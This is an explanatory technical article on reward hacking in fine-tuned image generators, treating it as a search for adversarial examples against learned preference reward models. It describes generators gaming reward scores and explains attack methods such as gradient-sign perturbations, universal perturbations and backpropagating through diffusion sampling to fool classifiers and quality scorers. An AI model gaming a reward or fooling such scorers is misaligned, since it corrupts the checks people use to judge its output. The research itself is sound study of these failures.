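# Reward hacking in image generators as a search for adversarial examples against the reward model

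## Image generators, learned rewards and adversarial examples

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt and an array of random numbers. It learns to do this by training on a very large collection of captioned images. Developers often then train it again, more briefly, to make its pictures more attractive or more faithful to the prompt. Paying people to judge every picture made during this second stage would cost too much, so developers use another neural network, called a reward model. It takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single score meant to predict human preference. The second stage adjusts the generator to raise this score.

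Tuning an image generator against a reward model can raise the model's score while making the pictures worse, which researchers call reward hacking. One explanation draws on an older problem in machine vision, the adversarial example, which is an input altered in ways that mean little to a person but greatly change a network's output. On this view, tuning the generator is in effect a search for images that the reward model overrates.

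### From noise to image

Most image generators are diffusion models. Their training starts from a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The index t sets the noise level. As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows. The network, with weights θ, predicts ε from the mixture, the noise level and the prompt c, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

Generation runs in the other direction, starting from an array of pure noise, x_T. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current array. Removing that estimate gives a guess at the finished image, and the sampler mixes this guess with a smaller amount of the estimated noise to get the next array. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps and the DDIM sampler, which adds no fresh randomness during sampling. With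 such a sampler, the same weights, prompt and starting noise always give the same picture, so we can write the picture as a function, x₀(θ, c, x_T), and differentiate it from end to end. Flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3 are trained differently but also turn noise into an image over a series of steps.

Few of these models work on pixels directly. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people can barely perceive, and that a diffusion model working on pixels wastes computation on it. They therefore first trained an encoder, which compresses the image into a smaller array called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into pixels in a single pass. With a compression factor of 8, an image 512 pixels wide becomes a latent 64 cells wide.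 The diffusion model then does all its denoising on latents, and the decoder runs only at the end. *PiD* (2026), a paper on better decoders, also says that training and generation take much less computation this way.

Reward models score pixels, so any signal from the reward must pass back through the decoder to reach the diffusion model. The generator can only produce images that the decoder can output.

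Tuning rarely touches all the weights. The usual tool is a LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, the adapter freezes W₀ and adds a second, trainable path:

h = W₀x + BAx

A and B are thin matrices, so their product has low rank. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights, while a rank-4 adapter has 8,000. B starts at zero, so the tuned generator is identical to the original when training begins. Clark and colleagues also multiplied the adapter's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1 to get generators between the original and the tuned one.

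### Scores learned from people

Many reward models start from CLIP, a network with an image encoder and a text encoder. The encoders turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training on captioned images makes the two lists more similar when the picture and caption belong together. Their similarity then measures how well a picture fits a text, but not how much people like the picture, so developers train CLIP further on human judgements.

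PickScore is a typical case. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which users typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked one or declared a tie. They trained a version of CLIP on about 584,000 of these choices. The score is the inner product of the text and image encodings times a constant, and training fits the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

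P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of pairwise loss on 136,892 compared pairs, but started from BLIP, another network trained on images and text, and combined its image and text features before computing the score. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) returned to CLIP and trained it on 798,090 choices by hired annotators over about 434,000 images.

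The LAION aesthetic predictor is cruder and takes no prompt. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a small network on top of CLIP's image encoding, trained on ratings from 1 to 10 instead of choices between images. Most of the ratings came from a photography competition website and a few hundred AI enthusiasts. As of January 2026, LAION, the non-profit behind the predictor, had released no replacement.

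PickScore predicted held-out user choices with 70.5% accuracy. Friends and colleagues of its makers, guessing what the original users had picked, scored 68.0%. Random guessing and the LAION predictor both scored 56.8% under the same treatment of ties. ImageReward agreed with its own test annotations 65% of the time, about as often as two of its annotators agreed with each other. Even before anyone optimises against them, the better reward models are rough approximations of human preference, partly because the judgements behind them are noisy.

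Another weakness of the pairwise loss is that it constrains the score only on images like those that people compared. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier collections for consisting mostly of pictures from older diffusion models. Their successor to HPSv2 adds newer generators and real photographs, for a total of 1.17 million comparisons, and replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images). It also predicts a spread around each score, so that pairs on which annotators were unsure influence training less. Older reward models are still in use, though. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned generators on PickScore as well as on HPSv3, and compared both with a newer kind of reward. To compute it, a language model breaks the prompt into yes/no questions, and a vision-language model answers them for the image.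 The reward is the share of yes answers.

### What the tuning maximises

With a generator x₀(θ, c, x_T) and a reward model r, the goal of the tuning fits on one line:

maximise over θ: E[ r(x₀(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

The average E runs over prompts and starting noises. Direct reward fine-tuning, the approach of Clark and colleagues, differentiates this expression with respect to θ and changes θ in the direction that increases it. By the chain rule, each step multiplies the reward gradient, which is the direction in pixel space in which r rises fastest, by the derivative of the image with respect to the weights. The image can therefore move along the reward gradient only as far as changes in θ can produce the necessary changes in pixels. Policy-gradient fine-tuning has the same objective but uses only the scores of sampled images.

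Nothing in the formula keeps the generator near its starting point. A common remedy is a KL penalty, which *GARDO* (2025) writes for image generators as

maximise over θ: E[r] − β · KL(tuned generator ‖ original generator)

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned generator's distribution of outputs has moved from the original's, and it grows large when the tuned generator often makes pictures that the original would almost never make. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. Xu and colleagues' tuning method instead limits the movement by keeping some of the original training loss. Clark and colleagues' objective includes neither a KL penalty nor the original training loss.

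Let r* be the true preference, meaning how people would actually judge an image. Reward hacking occurs when r rises but r* falls or does not rise to match. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it through the gap r* − r, with optimisation shifting outputs toward regions where r is high and r* is falling. Under the stricter definition in *GARDO*, a reward is hackable if some generator that maximises r does worse on r* than the original generator. The looser definition suits experiments better because real tuning runs stop well short of the maximum.

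Nobody can compute r*, so experimenters rely on small panels of people or on a held-out reward, which is a second reward model not used in the tuning. For example, Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but the share of prompt requirements that the pictures met, as measured by the held-out yes/no checklist, fell by roughly 14%. This is hacking if people care about those requirements, but it could also be a fair trade of accuracy for beauty, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

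The definition leaves open how the gap arises. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic visual artefacts with high scores under every type of reward it examined, which sounds like an adversarial effect. Clark and colleagues, however, use "reward hacking" for a generator that comes to produce nearly the same high-scoring picture repeatedly, and that picture need not contain anything strange.

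### Two searches side by side

For a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, an adversarial example is an image x plus a perturbation δ such that the predicted category changes although a person would see the same thing as before. To find one, an attacker takes f, the classifier's output for some wrong category, and solves

maximise over δ: f(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

The bound ρ keeps the change too small to matter to a person. The simplest attack takes one step of length ρ along the gradient of f. A common explanation for why such a small step can be enough is that networks behave almost linearly near an input, so many tiny changes add up.

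Kim and Sim (2026) draw an analogy between reward hacking and adversarial attacks in the introduction to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, and their list of contributions identifies hacking as "a form of adversarial attack". The formulas for the two have the same basic structure.

| | Adversarial attack | Reward tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | maximise f(x + δ) | maximise E[ r(x₀(θ, c, x_T), c) ] |
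| Frozen network | the classifier f | the reward model r |
| Score to raise | output for a wrong category | predicted preference |
| What the search adjusts | the pixels, through δ | the pixels, through the weights θ |
| Limit on the change | ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ | none in the formula |
| Scope of one solution | usually a single image | every prompt and starting noise |
| Reachable inputs | any pixels within the bound | only what the generator can draw |

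The missing bound is the most serious difference. An attacker knows that the right answer has not changed, because the bound ρ keeps the change to the image too small to alter it. A tuned generator may draw a completely different picture, which may deserve its higher score, so a rise in r alone is not evidence of an attack. Someone has to show that part of the rise comes from non-semantic features, which are patterns that move the score but that no person would count as answering the prompt or improving the image. A KL penalty, a low-rank adapter and early stopping each limit the change somewhat, but none of them limits it pixel by pixel.

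Sharing one set of weights across all prompts, however, makes the search harder. An attacker can tailor δ to a single image, whereas a generator gains the most reward from a trick that works on nearly all its images. The closest equivalent in the attack literature is the universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier on many images. If the parallel holds, hacked generators should show recurring textures or marks more than a different oddity for each prompt. The search is also restricted to images the generator can draw, and its decoder may be unable to render the exact grain that would follow the reward gradient. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection this gives.

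### What the parallel predicts

Kim and Sim do not set out a list of predictions, but three follow from their account and from the work they build on.

Kim and Sim suppose that a reward model is most trustworthy where its score changes slowly between neighbouring images, and that hacking exploits regions where the score changes quickly. If so, a change too small for a person to notice should remove much of a hacked image's advantage. The resulting drop in score has to be compared with the drop for ordinary images, because a well-chosen perturbation can lower the score of almost any image. Kim and Sim call the largest such drop "reward sharpness", and they report that it was higher where held-out scores were lower.

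The gains should also fail to carry over to a held-out reward, since a pattern that exploits the quirks of one network need not raise another's score. This is the weakest of the three tests. Adversarial examples made for one classifier often work on others too, and PickScore and HPSv2 are both derived from CLIP, so they may well have some of the same flaws. ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, is probably a more independent check on either. A failure to carry over is also ambiguous, because two reward models can score the same image differently when they reward different qualities, as HPSv3 and the checklist seem to.

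Finally, a more robust reward model should lead to less hacking. The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst-case version of each training image within the bound ρ instead of to the image itself. Kim and Sim cite earlier work on classifier guidance, which uses a classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model as it generates an image. Ordinary classifiers made the images worse, and adversarially trained ones reduced the damage. Kim and Sim consider an equally robust reward model impractical because it would need a larger network and more labelled data, so they smooth an existing one instead. Making the reward model more robust is the most telling test, because it changes the supposed cause of hacking and leaves the rest of the tuning the same. A preference for bright colours learned from annotators' choices would survive adversarial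 training, so hacking that persists with a robust reward model probably has a source other than adversarial examples.

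## Why many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in score

The parallel between reward tuning and adversarial attacks matters only if a network's score can change a great deal while the picture barely changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that image classifiers have this weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each image that a network classified correctly, they chose a wrong category and used an optimiser to find the smallest change that would make the network choose it. They succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network classified all the altered example pictures in the paper as ostriches.

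Random changes reduced accuracy far less than optimised ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, optimised changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1.0 made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples sit in improbable "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling rarely hits.

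In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, the linearity hypothesis, which attributes adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks around an input. Their best-known example starts with a photograph of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

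Finding this change took no lengthy search. If J is the network's training loss for image x and correct category y, the change is

δ = e · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss J. The fast gradient sign method, or sign attack for short, uses only the sign of each effect and moves every pixel value by e in the direction that increases the loss. Replacing J with the score r turns this into an attack on a reward model.

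### The arithmetic for a linear score

Suppose that a score is just a weighted sum of the n numbers that make up an image:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who adds δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed e in size, the term wᵢδᵢ can be at most e|wᵢ|. It reaches that value when δᵢ = e · sign(wᵢ), which means brightening the values with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights. All the terms then push the same way, and the total gain is

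e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e·m·n

where m is the average size of a weight. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the terms cancel. The expected gain is zero, and its typical size is the standard deviation, e√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which comes to about e·m·√n when the weights are similar in size. The aligned change therefore beats the random one by a factor of about √n.

Reward models built on CLIP commonly take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 150,528. Let m be 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration, and let e be 1/255, one brightness step in an 8-bit image:

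aligned: (1/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 0.59

random: (1/255) × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.0015

The score lead of 0.59 is about 388 times the lead from the random change. If we put these scores into the pairwise formula used to train reward models, a lead of 0.59 gives a predicted 64% chance that a person will prefer the altered picture, although people could not tell it from the original. The random change raises the predicted chance from 50% to 50.04%.

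The MNIST result fits this arithmetic reasonably well. Each image has 784 pixels, so random noise would have to be about √784 = 28 times larger than an aligned change to move a linear score as far. Noise 16 times larger did less damage than the aligned change.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to accidental steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary picture). A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if everything else in the image is far stronger. A faint pattern spread over all the pixels may therefore contribute more to the score than the panda a person sees.

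### Image size, weight size and resizing

Some attacks limit the overall length of the change instead of the change to each value. Under the Euclidean bound ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ, the best change is proportional to the weights, δ = ρw/‖w‖₂, so values with larger weights change more. The gain is ρ‖w‖₂, or ρ·m·√n for weights of equal size. A random change of the same length typically gains about ρ·m, so the ratio is again √n. Moving n values by e each makes a change of length e√n, and setting ρ = e√n gives a gain of e·m·n, the same as under the per-value limit. In the worked example, ρ is about 1.52. Kim and Sim's reward sharpness uses a Euclidean bound like this one.

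Under the formula e·m·n, an attack gains more on a bigger image only if m stays the same as n grows. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected to the linear account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) because, with fixed weights, the scores of ordinary images also grow with n, so the attack gains nothing relative to those scores. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and found that a linear classifier became no easier to fool.

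Developers usually start training with smaller weights in layers that have more inputs, so that the outputs stay about the same size. The table shows the gains under three scaling rules, where c is a constant.

| Typical weight m | Aligned change, each value within e | Random change of ±e | Aligned change of length ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | e·c·n | e·c·√n | ρ·c·√n |
| c/√n | e·c·√n | e·c | ρ·c |
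| c/n | e·c | e·c/√n | ρ·c/√n |

The middle row is the realistic one for a newly initialised network. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) proves this growth with √n for a wide range of architectures and reports experiments showing a similar trend after ordinary training. So bigger inputs probably make a network easier to fool, though the effect grows more slowly with input size than the simplest version of the argument implies. The advantage of an aligned change over a random one is √n in every row.

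A reward model rarely receives the generator's picture at full size, because software first shrinks it to the network's input size. Suppose an image is 896 pixels wide and the software averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels to reduce the width to 224. A pattern that alternates between neighbouring pixels then averages out to nothing. An attacker can avoid this by taking the gradient through the resizing step, which yields a pattern of blocks four pixels wide. Each full-size pixel has only a sixteenth of the weight, but there are sixteen times as many of them, so the aligned gain is still 0.59. The typical gain from random noise falls from 0.0015 to 0.0004. Resizing therefore gives no protection against a search that follows the reward gradient, but it forces the pattern to be coarse enough to survive the averaging, which also makes it easier for a person to notice. Real resizing filters overlap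 instead of averaging separate blocks, but they also suppress the finest grain.

### From a weighted sum to a network

A reward model is not a weighted sum. For a small enough change, though, any smooth function is close to one, with the gradient in the role of the weights:

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + ∇r(x)·δ

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this step to networks that rate picture quality. If each pixel value can move by at most e, the largest possible change in score is about e times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. This equals e·m·n, where m is the average absolute size of a gradient entry and n is the number of entries. The approximation is certain to hold only for very small e. Whether it holds at 1/255 or 8/255 depends on the curvature of the score and has to be tested.

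Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect the linear approximation to hold even for fairly large pixel changes. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. One common part is the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The main evidence is how well an attack derived from the linear approximation works. Logistic regression, where the approximation is exact, misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s before a sign attack with e = 0.25 and 99% after it. At the same e, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

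Training on attacked images also protects a network better than training on random noise, which is consistent with the arithmetic. After training on sign-attacked digits, the deep network's error rate under attack was 17.9%. After training on digits with random changes of ±e, the same size as the attack, it was 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel, so the network is almost never trained on coordinated ones.

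A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its sign-attacked version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong. The effects of many small pixel changes can still add up to a large one if the slope changes at every border, provided that it mostly keeps the same sign along the way. When Goodfellow and colleagues traced a network's outputs for one digit as e increased, the lines bent visibly but kept going in the same direction for long stretches. The 2019 result does undermine any claim that one gradient predicts the exact size of the gain.

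Linearity also helps explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks. A change only needs to point roughly along the second network's gradient, and networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. The size of the change matters a lot. Szegedy and colleagues made the smallest changes that fooled one small network, and only 6.6% of the altered digits fooled a slightly larger one. Goodfellow and colleagues used bigger changes aimed at one of twelve networks, and the average of all twelve misclassified 87.9% of the digits. If reward models behave the same way, a held-out reward model will catch a faint exploit more reliably than a strong one.

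### Where the sensitive directions come from

The linearity hypothesis explains how small changes add up. It explains less about why training gives a network large weights on patterns that mean nothing to people, which is the question the rival accounts mostly address.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. Natural images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of possible pixel arrays. A classifier must separate the categories within this sheet, but the training images do little to determine the angle at which its boundary crosses the sheet. If the boundary lies nearly along the sheet, a small change that moves an image off the sheet can push it across the boundary. A defender of the linear explanation could respond that a tilted boundary is the same thing as large weights in directions where natural images barely vary. Tilting would then explain which weights are large,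 and the score would still change because many small pixel changes, each multiplied by its weight, add up.

A reward model has no decision boundary, but its score can tilt in the same way, because the pairwise loss barely constrains the score in directions in which the compared pictures hardly differ. Boundary tilting would therefore be a natural explanation for why reward models can be fooled. The generator's own limits would also matter, since a generator that could only vary its images in the ways the compared pictures vary could not move in those directions.

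Justin Gilmer and colleagues gave a geometric account in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The networks made no errors on millions of random test points, yet an attacker could still find errors close to typical points. They proved that if a model misclassifies any fixed share of such a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n or faster. So when n is large, even a small region of errors is close to almost every point on the sphere.

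For a reward model, the corresponding condition is that some fixed share of images is overrated by at least a given amount. This is plausible for PickScore, which is a rough approximation. But photographs do not lie on spheres, and the theorem concerns only whether errors exist nearby. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) notes that geometric arguments in general show why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why one gradient step is enough to find them. It then proves that a gradient step does find them in fully connected networks with random weights. Later theoretical work, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), studies the convolutional networks common in vision. Reward tuning needs errors that a gradient can find, so geometry alone would not fully explain it.

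Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result applies more directly to reward models, because it concerns the size of a gradient and does not essentially depend on categories. It implies that a reward model with a larger input should be easier to fool, other things being equal. In practice they are rarely equal, because newer reward models differ from older ones in training data and architecture as well as input size.

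*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, departs furthest from the idea that this sensitivity is a defect. They argue that the sensitive patterns are real evidence of an image's category. The patterns predict the category on new photographs as well as on the training set, but people do not use them and small changes can reverse them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network would assign it to a randomly chosen category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, nearly all the labels were now wrong. A new network trained on these images still classified 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It could have learned this only from the faint patterns that the alterations had added.

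Preetum Nakkiran replied in the journal Distill the same year by constructing adversarial examples without such useful patterns. A network trained on them learned nothing that helped with ordinary photographs. Both kinds of adversarial example evidently exist, but the experiments do not establish which is more common in a given model.

Useful but fragile patterns could easily arise in preference data. Pictures from a better generator win more comparisons. If that generator also leaves a faint texture in its pictures, the texture predicts the winner, so a reward model would probably learn it. Tuning a generator against that reward model could then add the texture without the qualities that made the pictures better. A held-out reward model trained on similar comparisons may have learned the same texture, in which case its score would also rise, even though the pictures had not improved.

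These accounts are mostly compatible with the linear arithmetic. Whatever makes a reward model sensitive to a faint pattern, a search that follows the gradient can add up small contributions from every pixel.

### Attacks on networks that score images

Image-quality scorers closely resemble reward models. They predict how people would rate a picture, though usually without a prompt. Some compare the picture with an undamaged original, while others use only the picture. Their makers have studied attacks on them in some detail.

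Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, attacked VMAF, a video-quality score that compares a picture with its original, by adjusting pixels directly along the score's gradient. Changes of about 10 brightness units, or about 4% of the 8-bit range, in a restricted part of the image raised VMAF by about 60%, while the quality people perceived stayed almost the same. These changes were several times larger than those in the panda example. They then used the same method to restore images from noise, and again found large disagreements between VMAF and human judgement. This experiment is closer to reward tuning, since the optimiser had to produce a picture rather than just disturb a finished one.

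Liu and colleagues ran one-step sign attacks on four scorers that rate an image without seeing the original. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical (root-mean-square) change in score ranged from 15.5 points for MANIQA to 48.1 for LinearityIQA. These figures include shifts in either direction, so they measure how unstable the scores are, not how much an attacker could gain. For HyperIQA the change was 19.2 points, and the rankings of images before and after the attack were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

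In the linear argument, the score shift grows with the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Retraining with a penalty on that sum reduced HyperIQA's shift from 19.2 to 7.9 points and that of DBCNN, another scorer, from 32.8 to 19.1. This is better evidence for the argument than the attack's success alone, because it shows that reducing the gradient reduces the shift. HyperIQA lost some accuracy on ordinary images, where its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.90 to 0.86.

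Universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to any picture, also raise image-quality scores. They are the attacks most like what a generator could learn. *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three scorers, again without an original for comparison. The average gains were 0.47 for two scorers and 1.28 for the third, where 1 is the full range of scores the model gave on its training set. Attacks that moved pixels slightly without changing their brightness gained at most 0.10, so at least for these scorers, adding a faint texture raised scores much more than bending shapes did.

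None of these scorers takes a prompt as input, but CLIPscore measures the similarity between CLIP's encodings of a picture and a text. *FoCLIP* (Chen et al., 2025) attacks CLIPscore by adjusting the pixels to bring the picture's encoding closer to that of a chosen text, while a second term in its objective limits visible damage. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP, so this is about as close as one can get to attacking a preference reward itself. Training on human choices may have changed the sensitive directions, but the pairwise loss does not require their removal.

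Adding a little noise to a picture of a panda doesn't change what it shows, but it may slightly lower the picture's quality. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) points out that the correct score therefore shifts a little with the perturbation, which complicates adversarial training. When an attack raises the score, this shift makes the error larger, because the true quality has if anything gone down. Recent work shows that learned scorers remain easy to attack. In tests on a standard set of damaged images, the paper reports rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 under attacks that use the scorer's gradient, and 0.60 to 0.84 for its own hardened model. It also cites earlier findings that using a vulnerable scorer as a training loss for image restoration can lower the real quality of the results or introduce visible artefacts.

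Reward tuning sets no bound on the change, and a linear score has no maximum. In the worked example, moving each value by 8/255 instead of 1/255 would raise the gain from 0.59 to 4.7, and the pairwise formula would then predict a 99% preference for the altered picture. Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers far from their training images by feeding them 10,000 arrays of random noise. A deep network trained on MNIST assigned more than 50% probability to a single digit in 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% in these cases. A different kind of network, which responds only to inputs near stored prototypes, made no such errors. The comparison with reward tuning is loose because a generator cannot produce arbitrary noise.

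## A diffusion model trained to fool a classifier on purpose

A generator can't draw arbitrary pixel patterns, so it might be unable to draw adversarial ones. Clark and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this directly. They took Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They then tuned the generator so that the classifier would label its pictures "cat" when the prompt was "mouse". The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the wrong answer:

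r(x) = log p(cat | x)

Clark and colleagues did the same for the prompts "bear" and "dog". The tuned generator gave the animals cat-like textures and left their shapes mostly unchanged. The reward didn't penalize drawing an actual cat, so changing the texture was probably an easier way to get a high score. They published example pictures but no success rate, so the experiment shows that a generator can learn to draw such images, but not how reliably.

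These images are adversarial examples in a looser sense than the panda image, because a person can see the added texture and a tight bound on pixel changes would rule it out.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies too much on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) had measured this weakness in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant". When its answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time.

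In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the borrowed textures also contained small shapes and filled the background. When they removed one type of cue at a time, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% with local shapes scrambled. The cat-like texture may therefore have worked partly through the small shapes within it. They also found that models trained on images and text together came closest to human behaviour, so a reward model built on CLIP may be harder to fool this way than ResNet-50.

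Other papers have attacked the same classifier with a diffusion model. *AdjointDPM* (2023) also passed the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong category back through the sampling steps. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt's words, without changing the generator's weights.

### From the score back to the weights

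Clark and colleagues' method is called DRaFT, short for Direct Reward Fine-Tuning. They used the same algorithm to fool the classifier and to raise preference scores, changing only r. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and an array of starting noise.
2. Run all 50 sampling steps and decode the result into pixels. Treat the output of the first 50 − K steps as a constant, so that no gradient passes through them.
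3. Score the image.
4. Compute the reward gradient and pass it back through the decoder and the last K sampling steps, which gives the effect of each LoRA weight on the score.
5. Change the LoRA weights in the direction that raises the score.

Small experiments such as the classifier attack ran for 2,000 rounds of four images each, which took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips. The larger preference runs used 10,000 rounds of sixteen images each. Only the denoising network had LoRA adapters, and the decoder stayed frozen.

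Passing a gradient through 50 steps normally requires storing every intermediate result. Clark and colleagues saved only the latent at each step and recomputed the rest as needed. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, used the same technique in a similar method, AlignProp, and report that it reduced memory use from 512 to 15 gigabytes.

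### How far back the gradient goes

The main methods of this kind differ in which image they score and how many steps the gradient passes through.

| Method | Image scored | Steps the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | the finished image | all 50 |
| DRaFT-K | the finished image | the last K |
| DRaFT-LV | the finished image and n slightly altered copies | one per image |
| ReFL | an estimate of the finished image, made at a random late step | one |
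| AlignProp | the finished image | a random number, up to 50 |

DRaFT-LV makes copies of the finished image by adding a little noise and removing it with one denoising step. Summing the gradients from these copies reduces the variance of each update. With two copies, the generator learned about twice as fast as with DRaFT-1 (DRaFT-K with K = 1), for roughly 10% more computation.

Xu and colleagues published the tuning method ReFL with ImageReward. They found that a generator's estimates of the finished image all score badly early in sampling, but that after about 30 of 40 steps the scores separate good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random step after that point, estimates the finished image directly and scores that estimate.

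In Clark and colleagues' tests, small values of K gave higher HPSv2 scores than large ones. The untuned generator averaged 0.2695. After tuning on HPSv2, the average was 0.3467 with K = 1, 0.3500 with K = 5, 0.3431 with K = 10, 0.3116 with K = 30 and 0.3033 with K = 50. DRaFT-LV reached 0.3536 and ReFL 0.3427.

The chain rule suggests why. The weights act at every sampling step, so the derivative of the image is a sum over steps:

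dx₀/dθ = Σₜ (∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁)(∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ)

The factor ∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁ is a product of one matrix for each remaining step. If each step stretched a small change by 10%, a change made at the first step would be about 107 times larger after the other 49 steps. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew sharply with K. Capping the gradient's length helped a lot at K = 50, though not enough to close the gap, and made almost no difference at K = 1.

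In other experiments, K = 1 did worse than some larger values. Prabhudesai and colleagues also tuned on HPSv2, which they report on a different scale, and got 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with a random K. But when they passed the gradient through all 50 steps every time, their generator produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data. Xu and colleagues found that using only the last step made training unstable and the results bad. In video, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports an overall score of 53.16 with K = 1 and 55.38 with K = 4. The advantage of a very small K therefore seems to depend on the training setup. Still, *ImageReFL* (2025) reports that most implementations let no gradient through the early steps.

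Tuning with K = 1 can change large features of a picture as well as its grain, because the same LoRA weights act at all 50 steps, whichever step the gradient came from. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their adapter for ten steps at a time and found that early steps mainly affect content and late steps mainly affect fine detail. When Clark and colleagues switched on a DRaFT-1 adapter only near the end of sampling, it needed at least 10 to 20 steps to change the picture substantially. However, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found high-frequency noise in images from ReFL.

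### Which image changes are within reach

Let g be the reward gradient for one image. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the pixel values with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is

∇_θ r = Jᵀg

A plain gradient step of size η changes the weights by ηJᵀg. For a small enough step, the image and its score then change by

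Δx ≈ ηJJᵀg

Δr ≈ g·Δx = η‖Jᵀg‖²

An attacker who could edit the pixels freely would use Δx = ηg. The extra factor JJᵀ removes any part of g that no change in the weights could produce and amplifies the parts that small changes in the weights can produce. The score still rises unless Jᵀg is zero.

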